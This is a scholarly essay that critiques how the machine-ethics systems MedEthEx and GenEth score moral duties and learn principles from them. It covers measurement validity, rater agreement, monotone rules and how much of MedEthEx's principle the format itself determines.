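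The choice between +1 and +2 on autonomy depends on whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and that one-point difference can reverse MedEthEx's advice. A fully autonomous refusal must meet three conditions. The patient must understand his situation and what is likely to happen without treatment. He must also be free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, or values that will probably change over time. Each condition only has to be met "sufficiently", and Anderson and colleagues, who set the conditions, give no threshold.

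In one training case, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. The ethicist treats the refusal as fully autonomous, and the verdict is to accept it. *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (Pontier and Hoorn, 2012) describes a second patient who refuses the same antibiotic out of an irrational fear, perhaps because a relative died shortly after taking medication. His refusal isn't fully autonomous, and the verdict is to try again.

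Both men will probably die without the drug. The verdicts differ because an ethicist judged that one man was acting on his values and the other on a fear. Many people would agree, but other cases are harder. A man who joined the religion last month might change his mind by next year, and the definitions don't specify how settled a belief has to be.

Trying again to change a patient's mind always scores −1 on autonomy, however much the patient understands. In another training case, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he is cancer-free. Going through his test results with him again might help him meet the first condition for an autonomous decision. It still scores −1 on the published scale, the same as pressing a patient who understands everything.

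### Harm or a missed benefit

The cancer patient's scores are nearly the same as those of the man who refused a drug for his virus after hearing untrue rumours about it:

| Case and action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus: try again | 0 | 1 | −1 | |
| Virus: accept | 0 | −1 | 1 | preferable |
| Cancer: try again | 1 | 1 | −1 | preferable |
| Cancer: accept | −1 | −1 | 1 | |

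Only the non-maleficence column differs, so the opposite verdicts depend entirely on it. The drug would relieve some of the first man's symptoms, and the ethicist counted this relief as a benefit but not as preventing harm. The chemotherapy would give the second man a few more months, and the ethicist counted those months twice, even though dying sooner and not living longer are the same thing. Anderson and colleagues explain that refusing will lead to harm, because he will die sooner, and will also violate beneficence, because it denies him a somewhat longer life.

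If the ethicist had counted the months only once, as a benefit, the differences in favour of trying again would be 0 on non-maleficence, 2 on beneficence and −2 on autonomy. The virus patient's case has the same differences, but trying again is the wrong answer there, so no rule could fit both verdicts. The same conflict would arise if the ethicist had counted the virus symptoms as some harm, which is a natural way to describe being ill.

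The verdicts are reasonable, since a few months of life matter more than relief from some symptoms of a passing virus. The ethicist could have expressed this by scoring the chemotherapy as a large benefit, 2 and −2, with no effect on harm. The case would then have had the same scores as that of the man with the facial growth, where the verdict is also to try again. So at least two scorings fit the verdict on the cancer patient, and they differ on whether preventing harm is a reason for it.

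### A pedestrian and a bale of hay

For assisted driving, Anderson and Anderson published scores without saying what each level means. Three of the six cases involve harm to persons:

| Case | Take control | Leave the driver | Δ for the preferable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: speeding to get a passenger to hospital | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4: lone driver starts to brake for a bale of hay, with a vehicle close behind | 2 | −2 | 4 |
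| 6: driver heading for a person, not yet braking | 1 | −1 | 2 |

In these numbers, preventing a rear-end crash counts for twice as much as preventing a driver from running someone over, although a first-time reader would probably expect the pedestrian to have the highest numbers. On the general scale that the MedEthEx team used, −2 is a serious violation and −1 a less serious one, so hitting the pedestrian would be the less serious violation.

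There may be good reasons for this. The vehicle behind could be full of people. The rear-end crash is certain if the driver brakes suddenly, whereas the driver in Case 6 still has a moment to react. Or the ethicist may have been thinking of a high-speed crash. A critic could challenge each of these reasons, for example by pointing out that a pedestrian has no seat belt. But the 2014 paper gives no reason for the scores, and neither did Anderson and Anderson when they reprinted them in 2015. The speed-limit scores are easier to follow. A driver who is "greatly exceeding" the limit in Case 5 gets −2, and the driver hurrying to hospital gets −1.

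All scores ran from −1 to 1 until Case 4. According to the 2014 paper, that case needed a wider range for both harm and collision, but the paper gives no reason. If harm had been scored at 1 and −1, Case 4's differences would have been (1, 0, −2, 0, 2) for collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm. These differences don't contradict any earlier case, so the ethicist must have widened the harm range for some reason other than resolving a contradiction.

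The wider range had a consequence. After four cases, one clause of GenEth's rule read:

Δ staying in lane ≥ −1 and Δ respect for driver autonomy ≥ −1 and Δ prevention of imminent harm ≥ −3

The bound of −3 was just tight enough to exclude the reversed Case 4, which has a harm difference of −4. But in Case 6, which the ethicist hadn't yet entered, leaving the driver in control has a difference of only −2, so it met this clause. Taking control met no clause, so the rule at that stage ranked letting the driver hit the pedestrian above taking control. If the ethicist had scored harm in Case 4 as 1 and −1, the same procedure would have raised the bound to −1, and the rule would not have ranked leaving the driver in control higher.

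Case 6 corrected the mistake, as Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to do. The corresponding clause in the final rule has a harm bound of −1. Another clause requires only a harm difference of at least 1, so the hay bale's 4 and the pedestrian's 2 both satisfy it. If the ethicist had swapped the harm scores of the two cases, the final rule would still fit all six verdicts and reject all six reversals. A reviewer could therefore study every clause without learning that the ethicist had rated the rear-end crash as the worse harm.

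### Reliability and validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the word "construct" for something that people can't observe directly and have to infer, as a person's socioeconomic status is inferred from things like income. How far an action violates respect for autonomy is also a construct, so researchers can check scores for it with the standard methods social scientists use to test whether a measurement is reliable and valid.

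A measurement is reliable if similar inputs give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach focus on whether the results stay the same over time when the construct hasn't changed. As an example of failure, they describe a statistical model that scored a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. They leave out inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different people give the same score, because it matters less for quantitative methods. It matters a great deal for principle-induction systems, because a person rather than a formula produces the scores.

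Construct validity is whether numbers are meaningful and useful measurements of what they are supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. One of their examples is the software hospitals use to pick patients for extra care, which often estimates a patient's needs from the cost of their care. Black patients had less access to care and so had lower costs for the same needs. One program may have predicted costs well, but costs were the wrong thing to predict, and only 18% of the patients it selected were Black.

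Several of the seven aspects apply directly to duty scores:

- Face validity means that the measurements look plausible. Most of the driving scores do, but the pedestrian's doesn't, at least without an explanation.
- Content validity means that the measurement captures the whole construct and nothing else. MedEthEx's non-maleficence scores leave out unlikely disasters and harm to third parties.
- Discriminant validity fails when a measurement picks up part of some other construct. The cancer patient's few months appear under both non-maleficence and beneficence.
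- Convergent validity means agreement with measurements that researchers have already validated. The driving scores for harm could be compared with injury statistics for rear-end crashes and for pedestrians, but neither GenEth paper does this.

Jacobs and Wallach accept that people often need to measure things they understand differently, and ask them to state which understanding they are using. MedEthEx does this fairly well. Two ethicists might give different scores to accepting a patient's refusal of treatment because only one of them thinks that letting a patient die is harming him. Their disagreement is about values rather than an error of measurement, and Jacobs and Wallach want such disagreements to be "explicitly treated as such" and not hidden in mathematics. MedEthEx's published definitions at least let the two ethicists find the sentence they disagree about, which is not possible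 for the driving scores.

### What the Ethical Turing Test compared

Anderson and Anderson call their evaluation of GenEth an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's. In their version, an ethicist and the system respond to the same dilemmas, and the system passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. All five ethicists agreed with GenEth on 17 of the 28 questions, and a majority agreed on each of the other 11.

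The ethicists disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, which is the dilemma MedEthEx addresses. The team had chosen medicine partly because biomedical ethicists agree with each other more than most ethicists do. Anderson and Anderson comment that people are less likely to want a machine to handle such a sensitive matter.

The ethicists judged only actions, so the test provides no evidence that the scores are reliable or valid. If GenEth had learned the same rule from the swapped harm scores, it would have given the same answers in all six driving cases, and the ethicists would have agreed with it just as often.

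Percentage agreement on verdicts needs to be interpreted with care, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked 100 altered moral dilemmas to see whether the intended feature had changed. One answered yes every time and the other answered yes 98 times. They agreed on 98% of the dilemmas, but chance alone would produce 98% agreement with answers this lopsided, so kappa was 0.

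The four outside ethicists agreed with GenEth about 85% of the time. If each question had two answers, each right half the time, chance would produce 50% agreement and kappa would be about 0.7, which is good. Kappa would be lower if one answer was right more often than the other.

Rewording the questions as Anderson and Anderson proposed might well raise agreement on the verdicts. But if a question about the pedestrian points the reader to the features the project's ethicist had in mind, it becomes harder to find out whether other ethicists would have picked the same ones.

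GenEth could support a better test, in which two ethicists score the same written cases separately and compare the results. Anderson and Anderson say that when ethicists disagree, the program reveals whether they disagree about the features, the degrees or the relative weights. The published evaluation didn't include such a test.

The nearest thing to a second set of scores for MedEthEx comes from Pontier and Hoorn, who used its four training cases and two more in a different kind of program. They attribute the scores to *Deciding for Others* (1989), by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. However, their scores for the four shared cases are exactly half of MedEthEx's, and Anderson and colleagues had credited Buchanan and Brock with helping to settle the verdicts. Pontier and Hoorn's program reached the right verdict in those cases with a different decision rule, but this does not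 show whether other people would give the same scores.

### How far raters agree elsewhere

Recent research suggests that people can score moral qualities consistently if they have clear written instructions. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a scale very like MedEthEx's, which runs from −2 for extreme wrongdoing or grave crimes, through −1 for ordinary wrongdoing, to +2 for exceptional and often self-sacrificing virtue. Three people independently scored 229 short descriptions of acts. Their agreement was 0.948 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

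This result is encouraging for defenders of duty scores, but the task was easier than GenEth's. The researchers had added 80 of the acts as examples of extreme virtue or extreme wrongdoing, which raters can easily tell from minor lapses. The version of alpha they used also penalises a one-step disagreement less than a larger one, but in GenEth a single step on one duty can determine whether an action meets a clause.

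Agreement can be much lower with other material. For *MoralCLIP* (2025), a study of moral content in pictures, groups of three annotators labelled batches of 50 images. Their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.184 for fairness to 0.417 for care. Pictures are more open to interpretation than one-sentence descriptions, so these figures may be a poor guide to agreement on written cases. They may be more relevant to a car or a care robot, which has to start from something closer to a picture.

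People can also agree about a feature and still disagree about what to do. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.92 on what would benefit the person described but only about 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was preferable, even though they could see the consequences. This is another reason not to treat the ethicists' agreement on GenEth's verdicts as a substitute for agreement on its scores.

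High agreement on scores doesn't make them valid either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to language models that act as judges, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Comparing raters can expose random errors, but not an error that they all share. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit. It tested language models on scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, whose player controls humanlike robots. Three of the researchers independently scored 63 options as −1, 0 or 1 on harmlessness, obedience and self-preservation. Agreement was high (Fleiss's kappa was 0.878), and they settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

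In one scene, an android can shoot another android in exchange for information about androids that have turned against people. Shooting scored +1 on harmlessness, because the information would help protect humans, and refusing to shoot scored −1. The definition of harmlessness covers only harm to humans, including harm through inaction, so anyone who applies it carefully will probably give the same scores, even if they think refusing to shoot was the harmless choice.

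## What the case format rules out

GenEth learns from rows of duty differences, whichever duties and scores the ethicist chooses. Anderson and Anderson say this scheme minimises bias because it commits them only to features, degrees and duties. The scheme leaves the list of duties open, but it still limits what any rule can do with them. It assumes that only the difference between two actions matters, that the steps on a scale are equal, that a duty always counts in the same direction, and that a score can represent a relation between people. None of these assumptions is morally neutral, although an ethicist can work around some of them.

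### Only differences count

Suppose trustees have promised some retired workers to keep their savings safe. In one case, a stranger will go blind without an operation, which the trustees could pay for out of the savings. In another, fumes from a factory the trust owns will blind a stranger unless the trustees spend the same sum on a filter. Many people would say the trustees should keep the money in the operation case but spend it in the filter case, because causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one.

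An ethicist could write this view into the scores, with −2 for causing serious harm, 2 for preventing it and 0 for doing neither:

| Case and action | Avoiding harm | Keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Operation: pay | 2 | −1 |
| Operation: keep the money | 0 | 1 |
| Filter: pay | 0 | −1 |
| Filter: keep the money | −2 | 1 |

Subtraction then gives (2, −2) for paying in both cases. MedEthEx's definitions treat causing and allowing harm alike, but here the ethicist distinguished them and the subtraction removed the distinction. A rule that uses only these differences therefore cannot require the trustees to pay for the filter but not for the operation.

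Some philosophers would see no loss in this. James Rachels imagined Smith, who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and Jones, who plans the same thing but finds his cousin already drowning and just watches. Rachels thought they behaved equally badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Frances Kamm disagrees, arguing that if killing the culprit could bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. A single harm score fits Rachels's view but cannot express the distinction Kamm draws between the two men.

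The ethicist can fix this by splitting the feature into causing harm and preventing harm. Paying for the operation then has differences of 0 on not causing harm, 2 on preventing harm and −2 on the promise, while paying for the filter has 2, 0 and −2, so a rule can give the two cases different verdicts. GenEth would require a change like this if the ethicist entered both cases with opposite verdicts. But an ethicist who entered only the filter case would get no warning that the feature needed splitting, and any rule that fitted that case would also require spending the savings on a stranger's operation.

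The difference between two actions' scores also doesn't record how well or badly each action did, and splitting features doesn't fix this. In the driving case with the bale of hay, the ethicist scored collision −1 for taking control and −2 for leaving the driver alone, so both actions violate the duty. The difference is 1, the same as if both had satisfied it with scores of 2 and 1. For the same reason, a rule can't give extra weight to helping people who are badly off, because raising someone from −2 to −1 gives the same difference as raising someone from 1 to 2. It also can't set a fixed limit, such as never causing severe harm, because it compares an action only with the alternative.

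### Equal steps

Subtraction also treats every step on a scale as the same size, which MedEthEx's definitions don't justify. They use the terms "some" harm and "severe" harm, which put the levels in order but don't establish how far apart they are. An ethicist could just as well score severe harm as −4.

The choice can change a verdict. Suppose that a driver is speeding to hospital with a passenger who will suffer some harm even if they arrive quickly, and severe harm if the car slows down. On harm, leaving the driver in control scores −1 and taking control scores −2. On the speed limit, the scores are −1 and 1. The table applies the published six-case rule to this example, first with the original harm levels and then with 2 and −2 rewritten as 4 and −4:

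| Harm levels | Δ harm for taking control | Taking control | Leaving the driver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | −1 | meets the speed clause | meets the harm clause | tie |
| −4, −1, 0, 1, 4 | −3 | meets no clause | meets the harm clause | leave the driver in control |

The levels are in the same order in both rows. Of the six training cases, only the one with the bale of hay has a harm score of 2 or −2, and the published rule still fits it after the rewriting. The six verdicts therefore support both scales equally well, but the scales give different results for this passenger.

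Rescaling is safer in MedEthEx's 18 possible cases because the two actions in each case have opposite scores on harm and opposite scores on benefit. Stretching either scale therefore keeps the differences in the same order, and someone who then adjusted the bounds would get the same advice.

Equal steps cause further trouble when there are more than two actions. Anderson and Anderson say that a principle sorts actions into ranked groups, with equal preference inside each group. Suppose the car can leave the driver alone, sound an alarm or take control, and that these score 1, 0 and −1 on autonomy and tie on everything else. The last clause of the driving rule allows a loss of one step, so the alarm ties with each of the other actions. But leaving the driver alone is preferable to taking control, which scores two steps lower. The alarm therefore has to share a group with two actions that can't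 share a group with each other.

### When a reason changes sides

Every bound in a principle is a lower bound, so GenEth can learn only monotone rules, under which doing better on a duty can never make an action less preferable. Anderson and colleagues call it a "commonsense inference" that a verdict from a training case also holds in any case whose differences are at least as high.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy would reject this inference. He defends the holism of reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* defines as the view that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. For example, if something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, illegality usually counts against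 an act, but it can count in the act's favour when the point is to protest against a law that intrudes on private life.

Pleasure can also count in favor of one act and against another. Dancy describes a boy who squashes worms for fun, and thinks the boy's enjoyment makes the act worse. But if a boy jumps in puddles, it is better that he enjoys it. If pleasure is the only feature and enjoyment scores 1, GenEth has to accept a difference of 1 to prefer puddle-jumping with enjoyment, and reject the same difference to prefer worm-squashing without it.

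The ethicist can get out of this by adding a second feature, pleasure in a creature's suffering, with a duty to minimise it:

| Preferable action | Δ pleasure | Δ avoiding cruel pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping in puddles and enjoying it | 1 | 0 |
| Squashing worms without enjoying it | −1 | 1 |

A monotone rule now fits both verdicts. Under this rule, an action is preferable if it has less cruel pleasure, or if it has the same amount of cruel pleasure and more pleasure.

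Crisp's *Ethics without reasons?* (2007) gives this repair some philosophical support. He objects that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate, meaning that something more basic explains why they count. He also thinks some principles are hard to see as anything but invariant, for instance that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. If Crisp is right, some features always count the same way, and an ethicist who finds them loses nothing by using monotone rules. Ross's prima facie duties also count the same way in every case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes him as both an inspiration and a foil for later writers who doubt moral principles.

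Holists can accept that some reasons are invariant. Dancy claims that morality doesn't depend on there being enough of them. The practical question for GenEth is whether the ethicist's list contains only invariant features, and the published lists give some reason to doubt it. The eldercare robot has a duty to minimise non-interaction, which makes sense for a lonely resident. But more interaction might be worse for a resident who has just had bad news and wants to sit quietly. Respect for autonomy can outweigh the duty to interact if she has told the robot to go away, but otherwise the robot has no obvious duty to set against it.

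### Effects that don't add up

Holism is easy to confuse with a different worry that Kagan (1988) raised in *The additive fallacy* about arguments like the one from Smith and Jones. Even if these two men behaved equally badly, it doesn't follow that killing and letting die are equally bad everywhere. That inference assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate positive and negative effects, one for each factor, which Kagan called the Additive Assumption. One of his objections, as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports, is that someone else could produce an equally good pair of cases in which killing seems far worse. He also asked why the effects should add up and not, say, multiply. If self-defence multiplied the wrongness of killing by zero, killing an attacker might be no worse than letting him die, while killing anyone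 else would be much worse than letting them die.

GenEth's clauses don't make this assumption. When a driver is speeding to hospital, leaving him in control meets the harm clause however far over the limit he is, and taking control fails the speed clause because it would do harm, so changing the speed score makes no difference. When a driver is speeding for no apparent reason, the speed score decides the case. A duty can therefore matter in one case and not in another, which is part of Dancy's holism. Lower bounds rule out only the other part, that the same consideration can count for an action in one case and against it in another.

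Anderson and Anderson say that they proved formally that linear weights can't capture how duties relate. MedEthEx's four training cases bear them out. Here are the differences for the preferable action in each:

| Case | Δ non-maleficence | Δ beneficence | Δ autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious refusal of an antibiotic | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Virus | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Cancer | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Facial growth | 0 | 4 | −2 |

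A weighted sum would have to give every row a positive total. Adding the religious refusal to twice the cancer row gives (0, 0, −1), which has a positive total only if autonomy has a negative weight. Adding twice the virus row to the facial growth row gives (0, 0, 2), which requires autonomy to have a positive weight. So no set of weights can give every row a positive total.

However, this result depends on the equal steps between levels. If the ethicist scored a fully autonomous refusal 4 instead of 2 on respect for autonomy, the levels would keep the same order, but the difference of 3 would become 5. Weights of 5 for non-maleficence, 6 for beneficence and 10 for autonomy would then give totals of 6, 8, 2 and 4, so a weighted sum would fit all four verdicts. The Andersons may well be right that duties don't combine by addition, but these four verdicts support them only if the published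 numbers are spaced correctly.

GenEth's lane clause has a weakness related to the one Kagan criticised. It is a general conclusion about one factor, drawn from one comparison, although it doesn't add anything up.

### Promises and plans

Many moral considerations concern relationships between particular people. In their 2015 paper, Anderson and Anderson imagine a robot called EthEl that looks after residents of an assisted-living facility. EthEl gives each task a profile of duty scores. Ignoring a resident in distress would violate non-maleficence, so fetching a nurse takes priority over the robot's rounds. Fetching a book for someone who can't reach it satisfies beneficence.

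Suppose two residents want a book, and EthEl has promised to help one of them first. Their requests score the same on beneficence. An ethicist could break the tie by adding a duty to keep promises and giving the promised task a 1. But only the resident who received the promise can release the robot from it, so the score should change if she says she doesn't mind waiting, but not if the other resident says so. Someone has to apply this rule before assigning the score, because the score doesn't identify either resident.

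Desert has the same problem. In the case with the bale of hay, the harm score doesn't show whether the driver behind was following too closely, and so whether he was partly to blame for the danger. An ethicist who thought this mattered could lower the score or add a feature, but would first have to work out who was at fault.

Hooker and Kim's account of autonomy makes its relational side explicit. They think people act on plans of the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and that violating someone's autonomy means interfering with such a plan. If you plan to cross the street when no cars are coming, I violate your autonomy by pulling you back from an empty road, but not by pulling you out of the way of a car you haven't noticed, because you never planned to cross in front of a car. Stopping a thief from taking a bicycle doesn't violate his autonomy either, since his reasons for taking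 it fail the conditions for an ethical choice.

In all six driving cases, including the one where the driver is about to hit a pedestrian, the ethicist scored taking control −1 on autonomy and leaving the driver alone 1. On Hooker and Kim's account, if the driver hasn't seen the pedestrian, braking for him wouldn't interfere with his plan, and both actions should probably score 0. The verdict would be the same, but under the learned rule it would no longer involve overriding anyone's autonomy. However, Hooker and Kim don't analyse interference, which they assume is clear enough for practical purposes, and a car would need to know the driver's plan to apply their account.

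### Ten thousand shareholders

Hooker and Kim object that the innocent manager's autonomy would need a score of −10,001 to outweigh the gains of ten thousand shareholders. This objection applies only to a program that adds up scores. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes MedEthEx as such a program, one that chooses the action with the greatest weighted sum, but MedEthEx's published rule has threshold clauses. One clause makes an action preferable whenever its difference on respect for autonomy is at least 3, regardless of the other duties, and no other clause allows a loss of more than 2 on autonomy.

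MedEthEx wasn't designed for perjury, but its clauses are easy to apply to the example. The manager fully understands the situation and doesn't want to go to prison, so refusing to testify against her scores 2 on autonomy. Even if false testimony scores only −1, the lowest level on the published scale, the difference is 3. Refusing therefore meets the autonomy clause, and testifying meets none. The manager's score and the result are the same for one shareholder as for ten thousand.

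The same clause would protect a traveller who understands that he has a deadly infection, refuses quarantine and will infect ten thousand people. To allow an exception, an ethicist would have to add a bound on harm, and the scale would need a level for catastrophe, because MedEthEx's lowest level is severe harm to one patient.

The number of people affected has to enter the score somehow, but the format doesn't specify how. Suppose an ethicist extended MedEthEx's duty of beneficence to people other than the patient. A man refuses to give a blood sample for research because he misunderstands what it is for, and the sample would bring slight relief to ten thousand people. If slight relief is a small benefit however many people receive it, trying again to persuade him scores 1 and accepting his refusal scores −1, so the difference is 2 and the advice is to accept. If ten thousand small benefits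 amount to a large one, the scores are 2 and −2, so the difference is 4 and the advice is to try again. Philosophers disagree about whether small benefits to many people add up in this way.

### How far the format can expand

Anderson and Anderson anticipate some of these problems. They discuss two weaknesses that the computer scientist J. R. Quinlan found in attribute-value descriptions, which describe an object by its values on a list of attributes, much as GenEth describes a case. The list is fixed, and every rule has to be a function of the attributes on it.

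GenEth's designers answer the complaint about a fixed list by pointing out that the number of features and the range of each scale expand and contract to suit the current cases. This is a good answer for the split between causing and preventing harm, and for the boy's cruel pleasure. But only the features and their ranges can change. However many features there are, GenEth still subtracts one action's scores from the other's and still sets only lower bounds.

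An ethicist could avoid some of the trouble by keeping both actions' scores in each row instead of their differences. Rules could then refer to how bad each action is, and the size of the steps wouldn't matter. But this would double the number of columns, from five to ten for assisted driving, with only six cases to learn from. Splitting features also adds columns. Dividing harm into harm caused and harm prevented, and then into harm to the driver, to passengers and to people outside the car, turns one column into six. Each extra column gives the program more ways to fit the same few verdicts.

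The Andersons reply that principles do seem to be fully representable as functions of the attributes, with no need for higher-order relationships between features. Their only argument for this is the principles they have found so far, and GenEth couldn't have found any other kind. A plausible counterexample is the rule that only the person who received a promise can waive it. This rule requires the person who waives the promise to be the same person who received it, and a lower bound on a difference can't express that.

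GenEth's designers could reply that matters such as release from a promise belong in the part of the system that calculates scores, where they put time and probability. That would keep the learned principle short, but GenEth would not have learned the rule for such releases from cases and couldn't test it against them.

### Other ways to describe a case

Other machine-ethics programs are built on different assumptions. Marcello Guarini's neural network, published in 2006, classified acts of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable, depending on motives and consequences. Its cases therefore included the distinction between killing and allowing to die, which a single harm score loses. Neural networks in general don't have to be monotone, so a motive could count in favour of one act and against another. But a network doesn't produce clauses that a person can read, and someone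 still had to choose motives and consequences as the network's inputs.

Logic programs are closer to GenEth, which also uses inductive logic programming. They can describe a case with predicates, properties or relations with places for names, such as "x promised y to z". Dyoub and her co-authors argue that logic programs can state relations between the parts of a situation, which ordinary feature-based learning can't. One example in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, by Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, is an employee who gives a client's information to a second client without checking that the second client is authorised to have it. A predicate with places for both clients and the information can express exactly what went wrong. Their programs also allow negation and exceptions, so a consideration can count one way in general and the other way in special circumstances.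 Because a predicate is either true or false, there are no steps to measure.

The rules they publish are less ambitious. In the main example, a customer asks about a product and the employee answers that it is environmentally friendly, which isn't relevant to the request. The program learned from five examples that an answer is unethical if it is a sensitive slogan and not relevant. The three unethical answers were both sensitive and irrelevant, and the other two were neither, so either condition alone would have fitted the verdicts just as well.

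In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019), a person also supplies the predicates and marks which ones apply to each answer. The trainer of a customer-service chatbot marks the answer "Without our product you become fat" as exploiting emotions and spreading a false belief. A later example exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer judges it not unethical. The program then learns that spreading a false belief is unethical and leaves exploiting emotions out of the rule. Deciding whether a sales pitch exploits someone's emotions is a moral judgment at least as difficult as scoring it from −2 to 2.

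These predicates also drop some relations that the language could express. Whether an answer is relevant depends on the question, but in the slogan rule, relevance is a property of the answer alone. A customer who asks which product pollutes least would want to know that one of them is environmentally friendly. With the published facts, the program would still class that answer as unethical.

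## How much of MedEthEx's principle was learned

MedEthEx was given verdicts on only four cases and learned a principle that covers all 18 possible cases of its dilemma. Anderson and colleagues believe this result supports their approach to computing ethics. The dilemma is small enough that we can check by hand how much of the principle came from the four verdicts and how much from the way the team set up the problem.

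### The 18 cases

The 18 cases combine three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two kinds of refusal, fully autonomous or not. In the training set, the religious man's refusal is fully autonomous, and the refusals of the patients with the virus, the cancer and the facial growth aren't.

MedEthEx learned that one action is preferable to another if it meets any of these clauses:

- Δ respect for autonomy ≥ 3
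- Δ non-maleficence ≥ −1 and Δ beneficence ≥ −3 and Δ respect for autonomy ≥ −1
- Δ non-maleficence ≥ 1 and Δ respect for autonomy ≥ −2
- Δ beneficence ≥ 3 and Δ respect for autonomy ≥ −2

The published version also gives bounds of −4, the lowest possible difference, which exclude nothing.

For a fully autonomous refusal, the advice is always to accept. For other refusals, it depends on what is at stake:

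| Harm from refusing | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Large benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | accept | accept (virus) | try again (facial growth) |
| Some | try again | try again (cancer) | try again |
| Severe | try again | try again | try again |

In words, a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would violate non-maleficence at all or beneficence severely.

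### From 262,144 patterns to three

Each of the 18 cases has two possible verdicts, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to assign them. Many are absurd, such as trying again to persuade a patient when some harm is at stake but not when severe harm is. MedEthEx can't learn those because all its rules are monotone, which means that if trying again is right in one case, it must also be right when more harm or benefit is at stake, or when the refusal is less autonomous.

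On a 3 by 3 grid like the one above, a monotone pattern has a staircase-shaped boundary between "accept" and "try again", and there are 20 such patterns. The 18 cases fill two grids, one for each kind of refusal, which gives 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of patterns. But trying again can be right for a fully autonomous refusal only if it is also right for a less autonomous one with the same stakes, which leaves 175 pairs.

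(Twenty of the 175 would press a patient even when the treatment offers nothing. A rule made of lower bounds can't do this without also preferring acceptance in the same case, so strictly MedEthEx has 155 patterns to choose from. The training cases exclude those 20 anyway.)

The four verdicts then leave very little open:

| Verdicts entered so far | All patterns left | Monotone patterns left |
|---|---|---|
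| None | 262,144 | 175 |
| Religious refusal: accept | 131,072 | 20 |
| Virus: accept | 65,536 | 16 |
| Cancer: try again | 32,768 | 6 |
| Facial growth: try again | 16,384 | 3 |

The verdict on the religious refusal determines the most cases, all nine in which the refusal is fully autonomous. If a doctor should accept such a refusal when it will probably kill the patient, the doctor should also accept one with less at stake. The virus verdict determines two more cases, the cancer verdict four, and the facial growth verdict one, for a total of 16 of the 18.

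The monotone format and the verdicts both narrow the possible patterns. The format alone leaves 175, the verdicts alone leave 16,384, and together they leave three. But a person could have filled in the 16 verdicts without a learning program, by applying what Anderson and colleagues call a commonsense inference.

The nine fully autonomous refusals hardly required even the inference. Anderson and colleagues explain the verdict in the religious case with the general rule that a health worker must respect a competent adult's fully autonomous decision, because patients should control what happens to their bodies. This rule already covers all nine cases, and MedEthEx's autonomy clause restates it in numbers.

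New cases alone couldn't correct any of the 12 verdicts that follow from the training cases. Suppose an ethicist thinks a doctor should accept a refusal that isn't fully autonomous, although it will lead to severe harm and some loss of benefit. Adding this verdict as a fifth case wouldn't produce a rule that fits it, because no monotone rule can give both this verdict and the cancer verdict. The ethicist would have to withdraw a training verdict or change how cases are represented.

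### The two open verdicts

In the two cases still open, a patient refuses treatment and the decision isn't fully autonomous. The patient would lose no benefit by refusing, but would suffer some harm in one case and severe harm in the other. An example might be a man who feels well and refuses blood-pressure tablets because of a false rumour. The tablets won't improve his daily life, but they could prevent a stroke.

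MedEthEx advises trying again in both cases because of how it built the clause for the cancer patient. The differences for trying again with him are 2 on non-maleficence, 2 on beneficence and −2 on autonomy. The clause had to accept these while rejecting the reversed training cases. Only a bound on autonomy can exclude the reversed religious case, (4, 4, −3), and only a bound on non-maleficence can exclude the reversed virus case, (0, 2, −2). These two bounds are enough. A third, requiring a beneficence difference of at least 1, would also have fitted all the examples, but the program favors clauses that constrain fewer duties. Without that third bound, the clause also covers patients who stand to lose no benefit.

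Anderson and colleagues openly describe this preference as a bias of their implementation and say that other ways of dividing up the cases would work. They don't mention how much depends on it. They say that the principle supports Ross's insight that violations of non-maleficence should carry more weight than violations of beneficence. But the three monotone patterns that fit the training cases disagree on exactly this point:

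| Some harm, no benefit lost | Severe harm, no benefit lost | What the whole pattern implies |
|---|---|---|
| try again | try again | harm counts for more than benefit |
| accept | try again | harm and benefit count equally |
| accept | accept | benefit counts for more than harm |

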